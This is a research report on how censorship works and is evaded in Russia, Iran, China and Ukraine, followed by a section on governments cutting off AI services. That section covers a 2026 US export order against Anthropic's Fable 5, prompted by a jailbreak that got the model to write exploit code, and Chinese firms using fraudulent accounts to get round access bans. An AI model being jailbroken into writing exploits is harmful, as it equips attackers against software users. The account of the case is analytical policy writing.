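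Max grew from almost nothing in under a year. Only 6% of adults used it in August 2025, according to Levada Center's *Problems with mobile Internet and blocking of foreign messengers*. Проскура (2026), in *Max обошел Telegram по охватам и стал самым популярным мессенджером в России*, reports the figure of 86.2 million monthly users for June 2026, from the audience research company Mediascope. Much of this growth came from pressure by employers and schools, and some users reported that they could not open the state services portal without the app. (A claim that Max had 87 million daily users that same month can't be right on Mediascope's definition, since a daily audience can't exceed a monthly one.)

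A government can force people to adopt a substitute for an app without getting them to drop the original. Many people who installed Max still didn't trust it. The Straits Times' *Two phones and an app* (2026) describes an interior designer in Moscow who kept Max on a second phone for messages from clients and used a VPN on the first to chat with friends on WhatsApp. Even loyal officials did the same, according to sources close to the Kremlin.

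The decline may have stopped. In October 2026, CNews' *Впервые с начала блокировок число российских пользователей WhatsApp рвануло вверх* (2026) reported that WhatsApp's audience on Android phones had grown for the first time since the blocks began, and that Telegram's was growing too. WhatsApp's audience was still 30% smaller than a year earlier, according to Sostav's *WhatsApp впервые за год нарастил аудиторию в России* (2026).

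### Iran's filter and its shutdowns

Iran blocked Facebook, Twitter and YouTube in 2009, during protests over a disputed election. It blocked Telegram in 2018, when the app had around 40 million Iranian users, and Instagram and WhatsApp in September 2022, during protests over the death in custody of Mahsa Amini. It unblocked WhatsApp in December 2024. Each block sent more people to VPNs. Selling an unlicensed VPN is illegal, and in February 2024 the council that sets internet policy also banned using one without permission. Sellers have continued to operate, often through Telegram channels. Iranian politicians have repeatedly accused well-connected people of profiting from both the filter and the tools for bypassing it.

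Figures for VPN use in Iran are much less reliable than those for Russia. Officials and industry groups have said that as many as 80% of internet users or more use VPNs, often without explaining where the numbers came from. The anonymity network Tor publishes estimates of its users by country, which are better evidence of whether use is rising or falling. In September 2022 the number of Iranians who reached Tor through Snowflake, a tool that relays traffic through volunteers' web browsers, rose from very few to many thousands within weeks. In early October Iran learned to recognise Snowflake's connections and use dropped sharply, then partly recovered after the developers changed the software. Filtering could therefore reduce the use of one tool, but only briefly.

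A shutdown can stop VPNs altogether, because a VPN needs some connection to the outside world. The monitoring group NetBlocks measures shutdowns by comparing the number of Iranian networks and devices it can reach from abroad with the usual level.

| Start | Near-total phase | Connectivity at its lowest | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | About a week | About 5% of normal | $0.6 billion to $1.5 billion |
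| June 2025 | About three days | About 3% | No reliable estimate |
| January 2026 | About three weeks | About 1% | About $0.7 billion |

The 2019 shutdown came during protests over fuel prices, and the June 2025 shutdown came during a war with Israel. Iran cut the connection again when war with the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026, and kept most of the public offline for weeks.

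The cost for January 2026 is NetBlocks' estimate of about $37 million a day multiplied by 20 days. That daily figure is roughly 4% of Iran's daily economic output, and Iran's communications minister gave a similar one. NetBlocks multiplies a country's output by the share that depends on the internet. It doesn't subtract sales that people merely postpone or add lasting harm, such as customers who never return to a small online shop, so the true cost could be well above or below the estimate.

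Iran limits this damage in two ways. It has spent years building a domestic network on which banks, ride-hailing apps and Iranian messengers can work without a foreign connection. It has also given some journalists, academics and officials lines with little or no filtering, known as white SIM cards. In November 2025 the social network X, which Iran blocks, began showing the country each account connected from. Many Iranians were furious to learn that some politicians and pro-government commentators were connecting from Iran without a VPN.

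### Why did use rise?

Probably a few per cent of China's internet users use VPNs, and estimates suggest that the share has fallen, though they are poor. Three differences might explain why VPN use rose in Russia and Iran.

One advantage China had was that its companies established their own platforms before most people grew attached to foreign ones. Russia offers a way to test whether such alternatives matter, because the same government blocked services with and without good substitutes. Viber lost three-quarters of its users within months, while WhatsApp and Telegram were still open and did the same job. Facebook nearly disappeared, and Russians already had VKontakte, a domestic social network that half of adults use. YouTube had no close equivalent and kept more than half of its audience. Only about one adult in ten used its domestic rival Rutube in March 2025. This pattern fits the explanation,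 although the comparison is imperfect because Roskomnadzor at first slowed YouTube instead of blocking it outright.

The second is technical capacity. China was detecting unlisted relays by 2011. Russia mostly blocked VPNs by name and address until after 2024, when it began to target the protocols. Its people therefore had about two years to learn how to use VPNs while the filter was crude. Better filtering might have kept the number of users down in 2022, but it has not yet reduced that number, which kept rising after the filter improved.

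Enforcement also differed, mainly in the app stores. Mainland Chinese users can't get an unapproved VPN from Apple, and China blocks Google's store. In 2026, Russians could still download millions of VPN apps a month from Google. Russia had less to offer Google in return for cooperation, because the company had largely stopped doing business there. The two states treated ordinary users similarly, since using a VPN is legal in Russia and China rarely punishes people for it.

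The late blocks probably mattered most, because they created the demand for VPNs. Removing VPNs from the app store might have limited their use if people hadn't lost anything they wanted. By 2024, a Russian who had lost YouTube knew to look for a VPN and could ask a friend to send one.

### Allowing only listed sites

A blocklist blocks only what the censor has found. The internet's older address system has about 4.3 billion addresses, so blocking a million relays would close off only 0.02% of them, and a VPN provider could move to any of the rest. If the censor instead uses an allow-list, which blocks everything it hasn't approved, a new relay is blocked from the start unless its owner can get it onto an approved company's network, for instance by renting a server from a cloud provider on the list.

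In May 2025, Russia's security service, the FSB, began ordering shutdowns of mobile networks, saying that Ukrainian drones used them to navigate. To make the shutdowns bearable, the authorities introduced allow-lists later that year, which let several dozen sites keep working, including state services, some online shops, official media, VKontakte and Max. Almost all regions now have such lists. *The Great Russian Firewall*, published by OSW, a Polish government-funded research centre, calls the regular shutdowns a qualitative shift in Russian censorship.

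Svetlov and Koneva report about 37,000 hours of outages in 2025. This must be a sum over regions, since a year has only 8,760 hours, and it averages roughly two and a half weeks per region. Top10VPN, a site that reviews VPNs, used a method like NetBlocks' and estimated that the year's shutdowns cost about $12 billion, or around half a per cent of Russia's annual output.

When mobile internet went down, big Russian cities lost payment terminals, taxis and digital government services, among other things, according to Meduza's *Total chaos The Kremlin knows Russians are angry about new internet restrictions* (2026). Central Moscow had an outage of nearly three weeks in March 2026. In ExtremeScan's survey, 47% called shutdowns and blocked messengers the most painful restrictions, while only 16% said sanctions caused them inconvenience. President Putin's approval in a state poll fell from 75%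 in February to 66% in April, although prices, taxes and tiredness with the war probably contributed.

Before the September election, the government eased its crackdown slightly. Putin told lawmakers in April that it was "counterproductive" to concentrate on bans. By August, 63% of adults reported trouble with messengers in the previous month, down 11 points since March, according to the Levada Center. Officials also postponed a charge on international mobile traffic above 15 gigabytes a month, according to *Russia Postpones Planned Surcharges on Mobile VPN Traffic Until Later This Year* (The Moscow Times, 2026). A VPN makes all of a phone's traffic look international, so the charge would make heavy VPN use more expensive without blocking it. Text messages would rarely reach the limit, but high-definition video, at about 2 gigabytes an hour, would use up the allowance in under eight hours.

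The government has since put the charge back in its plans. The charge would do the state much less harm than a permanent allow-list, which would cut off programmers, exporters and anyone else who needs foreign sites the censors haven't thought to include. Russia has also announced a state-run VPN for IT professionals, much as Iran gives favoured groups better connections. The more people a government exempts, the less an allow-list harms its economy, but everyone with an exemption can pass on what they read.

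## Why do leaky controls still change what most people do?

A control that any determined person can evade may still change what millions of people do, because most people won't make the effort. Russia's blocks roughly halved the number of Russians using Instagram and YouTube, although a VPN can restore access in minutes. In China, probably only a few per cent of internet users get past the firewall.

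### Fear, friction and flooding

The political scientist Margaret Roberts described three methods of online censorship in *Fear, Friction, and Flooding* (2014). Fear means threatening or punishing people for what they read or write. Friction is extra trouble that discourages access, which Roberts compares to a tax on information, according to Stanford REAP's *China’s Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*. Flooding means publishing so much other material that people miss what the censor wants to hide, as Chinese officials have done by posting huge numbers of cheerful comments on social media to change the subject.

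Google's decline in China was partly due to friction. After a dispute with the company in 2010, the government slowed Google's services for years before blocking them in 2014. A person whose searches keep failing may blame the connection and switch to Baidu, a Chinese search engine that works reliably. Hobbs and Roberts (2018) suggest in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* that the government may have wanted to wean people off Google without giving them a sudden reason to get a VPN.

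Fear works only if the government punishes enough people to make its threats credible, and each punishment shows everyone else which information matters. Friction affects everybody a little, and many people never notice it, but it stops only those who don't care very much. Roberts's later *Resilience to Online Censorship* (2020) argues that to get round a block, people need to be aware of the censorship, have a reason to seek the information and have the means to reach it. A government that can't remove every VPN can still try to reduce people's awareness of the censorship and their reasons to get round it.

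### A few seconds' delay

Ukraine's ban on VKontakte, a Russian social network, is close to a pure test of the effect of friction, because people could legally get round it. In May 2017 the government ordered internet providers to block the site, mainly to limit Russian propaganda and surveillance during the war in the east. VKontakte had about 16 million users in Ukraine, according to figures from its owner reported in The Moscow Times.

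The ban did not apply in Crimea, which Russia had annexed in 2014, so Golovchenko (2022), in *Fighting Propaganda with Censorship*, compared users there with users who lived up to 50 km north of the border. Activity in the two groups had followed similar trends before the ban. Golovchenko's summary for The Journal of Politics blog (2021) reports that at least 90% of the users north of the border were still logging on a month after the ban, most likely through VPNs, but they posted much less.

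The VPN added only a few seconds to each visit. Someone who opened the site 30 times a day and waited five extra seconds each time would lose only two and a half minutes a day. But people often open a social network on a whim, and a short wait may be enough for the whim to pass.

After the ban, posting fell as much among pro-Russian users as among pro-Ukrainian ones, even though pro-Russian users had more reason to resent it. Their political conviction did not make them more willing to put up with the trouble of getting around it.

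A separate analysis of more than 300,000 Ukrainian profiles found that daily posts fell from 101,000 to 38,000. Euromaidan Press' *Two important results of Ukraine’s ban of VKontakte Russian social network* (2019) reports that the remaining users were more radical and more closely connected to each other. This is hard to reconcile with an equal fall in both camps. The less committed users may have left later, or the area near Crimea may have differed from the rest of the country. Many Ukrainians also had an alternative, and the Kyiv Post reported that they joined Facebook by the millions.

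Friction can also affect people who pass information on. In March 2022 the European Union banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik, though people could still reach them with a VPN. *Censorship in Democracy* (Caesmann, Grigoletto and Gschwent, 2026) studied 146,633 Twitter users in seven European countries, some in the EU and some outside it. After the ban, pro-Russian posts by users in the EU countries fell by 13.6% relative to those by users in the others.

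Nearly all of that fall came from posts that did not mention the two outlets. Other regular suppliers of pro-Russian material posted 14.5% less instead of filling the gap. Caesmann and colleagues think RT and Sputnik had provided ready-made stories, and that people found it harder to produce pro-Russian posts without them. But the data end two weeks after the ban, so new suppliers could have appeared later.

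### Do people simply not care?

Few people in China use the sites it blocks, but that doesn't prove the block works, because they might have ignored those sites anyway. That explanation doesn't fit VKontakte, which millions of Ukrainians used until Ukraine banned it. It is much harder to rule out for foreign news in China, which most people there have never read.

For an experiment reported in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) recruited 1,807 students at two Beijing universities in November 2015. They set aside 331 who already had a way around the firewall and gave about two-thirds of the rest 18 months of free access to a fast, reliable tool for bypassing it. The tool normally cost $25 a month and took less than a minute to set up.

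A 2018 draft by Chen and Yang reports that only 55% of students who received access and nothing else activated the tool, while 86% of students who won a free subscription to Youku, a Chinese video site, activated that subscription within a week. Even students who used the tool regularly spent almost no time on foreign news, and fewer than one in twenty visited news sites more than twice a week.

Fear probably wasn't the reason. The students knew that the tool logged their visits, but 77% of the men and 62% of the women still used it to look at pornography at least once.

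The results so far support the objection, but Chen and Yang had also encouraged some of the students to read foreign news for four months. The newsletters they sent about blocked news sites in the first two months had no visible effect. Then they ran four quizzes and paid $2.50 for each correct answer, which students could find on the front page of the *New York Times*' Chinese edition.

During the quizzes, encouraged students who had activated the tool spent an average of 5.6 minutes a week on the newspaper's site. They kept reading after the payments stopped, for the remaining year of the experiment. When the free access ended, about 23% of the encouraged students paid to renew it. (Five or six minutes may sound trivial, but American subscribers to the newspaper averaged only about 13 minutes a week on its site.)

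Reading foreign news also changed what the students believed. Those who read it trusted China's central government 1.6 points less, on a ten-point scale, than students who had not. They also expected economic growth to be 0.9 percentage points lower and were 13.5 percentage points more likely to plan to apply to graduate schools abroad. Another group received the same newsletters and quizzes but no way past the firewall, and their views barely changed.

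The students were therefore indifferent partly because they had never tried the foreign press. The firewall helps keep people from trying it, because a blocked newspaper can't easily advertise in China. In Chen and Yang's simulation, giving every student free access would raise the share who knew about the Panama Papers, a 2016 leak about offshore companies, by only 3 percentage points. Adding encouragement would raise it to 98%.

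Censorship may not have caused all of the indifference. Paying people to try an unfamiliar newspaper would probably win it some readers in any country, as Chen and Yang acknowledge. On the other hand, the experiment left out the 18% of students who already had circumvention tools and presumably cared most about blocked sites. Elite students in Beijing may also be more or less indifferent than other Chinese people.

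Hong Kong, which the firewall does not cover, offers a rougher comparison. Hobbs and Roberts estimated that about 1.7% of its internet users tweeted on a given day in 2014, compared with 0.026% on the mainland. The firewall can't explain all of this 65-fold difference, because mainland users' friends were mostly on Weibo, a Chinese equivalent of Twitter. But lower interest in Twitter alone seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

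In the short run, few people read foreign news, probably mainly because they are not interested in it. But when people already use a service, the block itself can clearly reduce use.

### How a block can backfire

On 29 September 2014, three days after large protests began in Hong Kong, China suddenly blocked Instagram. Until then, many people on the mainland had used it without a VPN. Hobbs and Roberts collected 419,279 Instagram posts from September and October that users had tagged with a location in mainland China. After the block, the average number of people in the sample who posted each day fell 47%, from 6,368 to 3,376.

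The share who kept their access could be higher than 53%, because a daily count falls both when people quit and when they post less often. It could be lower if people who tag their location are keener than other users. Hobbs and Roberts estimate that 8 to 16 million people got round the firewall to stay on Instagram. The range depends mainly on how many users they assume tagged their posts.

The app VPN Express went from the 1,229th most downloaded iPhone app in China to the sixth overnight. The new VPN users could also reach everything else China blocked, including Twitter. The number of new Twitter accounts from the mainland rose at least sixfold that day. Nearly 80% of the accounts these new Twitter users first followed were about entertainment or sport, but within about a day they were mentioning Hong Kong politics roughly as often as established users did. Views of blocked Chinese-language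 Wikipedia pages also jumped, including pages about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown, which long-time VPN users had probably read already.

Blocking a popular site can lead people to get a VPN, which also lets them reach material that was already blocked. Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. Suppose the price and hassle of a VPN together amount to $1 a week for someone who values Instagram at $1.50 a week and blocked news at 20 cents. If the government blocks only the news, the VPN isn't worth buying. If it blocks Instagram too, the VPN gives access to $1.70 worth of material, so the person buys it and gets the news at no extra cost.

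Some of the effect lasted. Among Twitter users who discussed the death of the dissident Liu Xiaobo in July 2017, about three times as many had joined in the week of the Instagram block as in an average week before it. About six times as many people as usual had joined that week, so they were roughly half as likely to discuss Liu's death as people who had joined in a typical earlier week. Within months of the block, the Chinese government began to interfere more with VPNs, possibly because so many people had started to use them.

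A crisis can also lead people to bypass a firewall, even if the government blocks nothing new. In *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China*, Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) found that the number of people in mainland China posting location-tagged tweets in Chinese rose by 40% as soon as Wuhan went into lockdown on 23 January 2020. It later settled about 10% above its earlier level. In Hubei, the province around Wuhan, the number doubled and was still that high 30 days later.

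People also read about topics unrelated to the epidemic. Views of pages about China's past leaders rose 42% relative to the rest of Chinese-language Wikipedia. The equivalent figures were 21% for the German edition and 17% for the Italian, while views of such pages fell on the same measure in the Persian and Russian editions. Wikipedia's public figures don't show where readers live, so some of the Chinese-language readers were outside the mainland. Foreign news agencies, citizen journalists and activists gained unusually many mainland followers on Twitter, almost nine in ten of whom were still following them a year later.

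However, Chang and colleagues estimate that only about 320,000 people, or roughly 0.04% of China's internet users, joined Twitter because of the crisis. Surveys also found that support for the Communist Party rose during the pandemic, although respondents may not have answered honestly.

### When does friction work?

The Instagram example also shows how a government could prevent a backlash. If a Chinese photo app had provided $1 of the $1.50 in value the person got from Instagram, the firewall would have kept only 70 cents' worth of material from them, less than the VPN's cost. Introducing the block gradually could have had a similar effect. If the government had slowed Instagram until the person's friends drifted away and it was worth only 60 cents to them, the final block would have brought the total value of blocked material to 80 cents.

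But in an epidemic, the news alone might be worth $1.20 to the person, who would then buy the VPN even without a new block. The threat of punishment makes people less willing to use a VPN, so it weakens the gateway effect.

Hobbs and Roberts expect a backlash when a block is sudden, the service is hard to replace and people have little fear of punishment. Golovchenko adds that a ban works best on a service that is already well known, because banning an obscure one might only draw attention to it.

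Of these conditions, a good substitute has the most support. The table compares six blocks, using the Levada Center's surveys for the Russian ones.

| Block | Close substitute | What remained afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, Russia, 2022 | VKontakte | 11% of users |
| Viber, Russia, 2024 | WhatsApp and Telegram | 26% of users |
| VKontakte, Ukraine, 2017 | Facebook | 38% of daily posts |
| Instagram, Russia, 2022 | None | 45% of users |
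| Instagram, China, 2014 | None | 53% of daily posters |
| YouTube, Russia, 2024 | None | 57% of users |

Every service with a close substitute lost more than those without one. But the measures differ, and what counts as a close substitute is easier to decide in hindsight. For example, Russians could have posted their photos on VKontakte.

There is less evidence that a gradual start helps. Google's slow decline in China caused no known rush to VPNs, but Baidu was a good substitute. Russia also started gradually, by slowing YouTube, but VPN use still rose sharply. That slowdown took months, while Google's decline took years, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that a gradual start can't make up for the lack of a substitute.

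The sudden blocks of Instagram in China and VKontakte in Ukraine both led many people to get VPNs. But Ukraine blocked little apart from Russian services, so a VPN there gave access to far less blocked material than one in China. The risk of a gateway effect, in which people who get a VPN to reach one blocked site also use it to reach others, is therefore greater for a government that already blocks a great deal.

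Friction also tends to leave a small, unusual group of people who get past the controls. Before the Instagram block, mainland users who tweeted in Chinese wrote about politics and technology more than Weibo users did. A censor, unlike a government trying to contain a dangerous capability, can often tolerate such a group because what its members learn spreads slowly. In the Beijing experiment, a student who read foreign news and knew about a censored event made a roommate only about 13 percentage points more likely to know about it.

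## What happened when governments cut off AI services?

Most people use advanced AI models through hosted access, which means they send requests over the internet to a model running on the provider's machines. The provider can refuse a request or turn the model off, whereas a company that sells radios or encryption programs can't take back what it has sold.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered a halt to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. It said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting the personal data it used for training. OpenAI closed the service to users in Italy and reopened it on 28 April, after addressing the authority's concerns.

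Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, tracked how often more than 8,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub in Italy, Austria and France published a release, a finished version of a program that others can download. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a release on a given day fell by about half in the first two working days of Italy's ChatGPT ban, then recovered.

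That halving is weaker evidence than it sounds. It was a fall of 1.2 percentage points from about 2.4%, and it was the only statistically significant result among the eight estimates in the study's main comparison, which covered four measures of output for two groups of users over those two days. Eight independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance about a third of the time. A further breakdown found significant falls in releases among programmers with older accounts and among those with few followers, but these were subsets of the same people.

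In 2024 Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced the study with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, which covered over 36,000 users and reached a different conclusion. Experienced programmers' overall output did not change, though they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days without ChatGPT. One possible reason is that ChatGPT's answers were often wrong and beginners lost time on them. In a test Kreitmeir and Raschky cite, ChatGPT got 52% of 517 programming questions wrong, and users missed the errors 39% of the time.

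*Beyond Code* (2025) estimates that the ban immediately lowered Italian programmers' productivity by 8.7%. It also points out that such estimates are too low if some people kept using ChatGPT through a VPN. For example, if a quarter of users did so, an average fall of 8.7% would mean a fall of 11.6% among those who lost access.

These studies differ on whether programmers did better or worse without ChatGPT. The effect was probably small, because the chatbot was only four months old and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also used OpenAI's technology, still worked in Italy. The ban is therefore a poor guide to how harmful losing a current model would be.

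The evidence on circumvention is also limited. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a significant rise in VPN searches and Tor use in 2023, but in 2024 they called the evidence "tentative". Neither measure shows how many people regained access to ChatGPT.

### ChatGPT in countries without access

OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. In the early months, people needed an internet address and a phone number from a permitted country to open an account. China also blocks the service.

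Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (*Where there's a will there's a way*, 2024) looked for traces of ChatGPT in preprints, which are scientific papers posted online before peer review. They took abstracts from before ChatGPT's release, had ChatGPT polish them, and trained a program to tell the two versions apart. ChatGPT overused certain words at the time, such as "delve" and "intricate". They then ran the program on new preprints and compared the results by country.

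By August 2023 the program detected ChatGPT use in about 12.6% of preprints. Bao and colleagues report that use was 7.7% higher in countries without legal access to ChatGPT, and generally highest in China. This gap appeared before the first major Chinese chatbot, Baidu's Ernie Bot, opened to the general public at the end of August.

False detections probably can't explain the gap. The program flagged some preprints from before ChatGPT existed, and almost all of those flags must have been mistakes. On the biology and medicine servers, it flagged 2.4% of these early preprints from countries without access and 2.0% from countries with it. On the other server, which mostly covers physics, mathematics and computing, the figures were 2.8% and 4.5%, so errors there would, if anything, make the gap look smaller.

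A bigger problem is that the program detected only abstracts rewritten by a chatbot. Chinese scientists have more reason than Americans to ask a chatbot to improve their English, and the program would miss an American who used ChatGPT only to write code. Bao and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing Asian countries where English is not an official language, and found that use was still higher in the countries without access.

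Researchers who studied preprints concluded that restrictions on ChatGPT had been ineffective in science. Their data show that the restrictions failed to keep ChatGPT use rare among scientists, but Chinese scientists might have used it even more without them. Scientists are also unusually likely to know how to get around a block, and one person with an account can polish abstracts for a whole laboratory. The study provides little evidence about Russia, because over 80% of the preprints from countries without access came from China.

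Providers have since tightened their restrictions. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking more of the traffic from unsupported countries that reached its models through other companies' software. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies more than half owned by Chinese entities, wherever those companies were based. But in February 2026 it reported that three Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic is not a neutral source on its competitors, but if those figures are right, organised buyers could still get access on a large scale.

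### The US directive of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations for defensive security work, as it had with the earlier Mythos Preview.

Three days later, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Within hours, Anthropic had turned off both models for all customers, including Americans, but its other models stayed available. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the licence requirement the first known US use of export controls against a particular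 frontier AI model.

The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do things its safeguards should prevent. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had got Fable 5 to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the government's side as told by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

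Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the threat and that the government had provided only verbal evidence. It said the technique mostly amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It also argued that no provider can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so the same standard would stop almost all new releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a law with a clear and fair process.

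Anthropic later tested the Amazon findings on other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tried could write the same exploit, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Anthropic's own small model, Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the order did not keep foreigners from the specific ability that had prompted it. But officials may have worried that a technique that bypassed the safeguards on minor tasks would also work on dangerous ones.

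The government has said little about its own evaluation. In July Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told Congress that the decision rested on an assessment of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether BIS had done this assessment, Kessler pointed to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic says that researchers from the same centre tested Fable's original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Kessler also said that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not formally reviewed the letter because the rules did not require it.

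### How access came back

Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first. On 26 June the department let a list of approved organisations use it again, along with foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Fable 5 remained unavailable, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) explains. Mythos 5 was more dangerous, but its users were a small group of known organisations that officials could check one by one, which they could not do for the general public.

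On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. (S&P Global calls this a partial reversal, but Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* also records the order as revoked.) Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also refused harmless programming requests more often.

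Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on rules for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department kept the right to bring the controls back if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed. The government had therefore used 18 days of export controls to get commitments that also covered future models.

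### Why nationality was the wrong line

Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A provider can usually estimate where a request comes from, and OpenAI uses this to block countries, although people evade the blocks. But the order applied by nationality, so it covered a French student in Boston with an American phone number and bank card, and did not cover an American on holiday in Paris. Anthropic could not have determined from location or payment details which of them was foreign.

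Many requests also reach Claude indirectly. A company may build Claude into its own software and send thousands of employees' requests through a single account. Greenberg Traurig warned its clients that they might have to work out which of their foreign staff could reach the models, even indirectly. Anthropic would have needed that information from every business customer before it could safely restore service to any of them.

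A provider could check users' passports in advance, as banks do, and so apply a nationality rule without turning the model off for everyone. But this would take months to set up for a service that, according to Anthropic, reached hundreds of millions of people. Some users would borrow or buy other people's accounts, as the fraudulent accounts from China suggest. Organisations are much easier to check, and the department restored Mythos 5 by checking them.

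### Is using a model an export?

The Fable order raised a different question from the encryption cases of the 1990s. Those cases concerned code that people wanted to send abroad, whereas the model in the Fable order never left the provider's machines.

US law also treats some disclosures inside the country as exports. For example, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign employee in California has made a "deemed export" to the employee's home country. The dispute is over whether answering someone's question releases the technology behind the answer.

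Rozenshtein considers three things the government might have been controlling. The model weights are clearly technology, but ordinary users never receive them, so a rule about weights would affect only some of Anthropic's foreign staff. Some of the model's answers could count as technology if they contained information needed to build a controlled product, such as software for cyberattacks. But that would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters couldn't stop such answers. The third possibility, that any remote use of a model is an export, is the hardest to defend.

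BIS itself had taken the opposite view of similar services. It has published several opinions since 2009 that treat cloud services as outside its controls, according to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank IAPS. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 for a bill that would let BIS regulate remote access. Congress would have had little reason to consider the bill if BIS clearly had that power already. BIS's November 2026 rule on rented chips avoids this uncertainty by requiring a licence for the chips themselves.

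The government could reply that access can reveal what a model has learned. In distillation, a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a second model on the answers. The second model gains some of the first model's abilities, even though the developer never sees the first model's weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this reply unconvincing because the deemed-export rule covers source code but not finished programs, even though programmers can work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code.

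The order also fitted poorly with the rule cited in the letter. That rule concerns military intelligence users from certain countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter covered every foreigner. Rozenshtein thought the legal basis was at least plausible, but he was writing the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The later Harvard essay expressed more doubt, which seems right for remote use.

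Legal doubts did not delay the order's effect. Anthropic objected publicly but complied at once. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a customer, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026), but the models had already been off for 11 days. Kessler told Congress that AI companies now knew BIS had tools to limit the spread of their models. A company that depends on the government's goodwill may obey a legally weak order rather than fight it.

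### What did users lose?

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 programmers who had started using Fable 5 before the order. In the three days they had access, 82.3% of their proposed code changes named Fable 5 as the model that had helped. During the suspension, 0.9% named Fable 5 and 74.6% named Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best remaining model. This cut-off was far more complete than any of the website or radio blocks described earlier.

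The programmers' output barely changed. The share of their changes that made it into the finished project within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5 than without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They proposed about five changes a day both before Fable's release and during the suspension.

This is another case of substitution, since Opus 4.8 could do most of the same work. But the measure could hardly have shown a large loss, because over 90% of changes were already being accepted before Fable's release, and in a sample that Hua checked, the programmers approved 95% of the accepted changes themselves. The study also did not measure whether people put off harder tasks. Organisations that used Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems may have lost more, because it was especially good at security work.

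After the suspension, only 26.9% of these programmers' changes named Fable 5. The order may have discouraged some people from using it, but from 8 July Anthropic also required subscribers to pay for it with usage credits, so the lower figure doesn't show that the order had a lasting effect.

The cut-off lasted only eighteen days, which gave foreigners little time to move to Chinese models or build their own, so it shows little about how they would respond to a longer one. It also didn't test how well a ban on foreigners alone would hold, because access was off for everyone and a VPN couldn't restore it. Some European politicians called Washington's power a "kill switch" and said that Europe needed its own AI. If their governments act on that, Washington will have weakened its power by using it, because it can cut off only models that American companies host.

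## Can the spread of model weights be restricted?

The US government could get Fable 5 turned off because Anthropic kept the model's weights on machines it controlled. But anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run the model without the developer's help, so a letter to the developer can't stop them. A state's control over a model therefore depends on who has the weights.

### Copying and running a model

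Training a model means adjusting billions or trillions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until its answers improve. The developer stores the finished weights as ordinary files, whose size is easy to estimate:

size = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters that the Chinese company released in July 2026. The download is 1.56 terabytes (TB), according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Stored at 4 bits (half a byte) each, the parameters would take up 1.4 TB. The format also stores a byte of scaling information for every 32 parameters, which adds about 0.09 TB, and the remainder is probably because parts of the model use more precise numbers. At two bytes per parameter, a common format in training, the weights would take up about 5.56 TB, as Wallstreetcn's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练* calculates.

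Copying model weights costs almost nothing. Someone with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could download K3's weights in three and a half hours and store them on a portable drive.

Running K3 costs much more, because a computer must hold all the weights in fast memory to answer quickly. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips has about 2.3 TB of such memory, enough for the weights and the text the model is working on. *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万* (张, 2026) puts the minimum cost at 2 million, presumably yuan (about $290,000).

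A patient user could run K3 on a cheaper computer that reads the weights from a disk. K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters, or about 55 gigabytes, for each token (a word or part of a word). A disk that reads 10 gigabytes a second would need five or six seconds per token, so a 1,000-token answer would take about an hour and a half.

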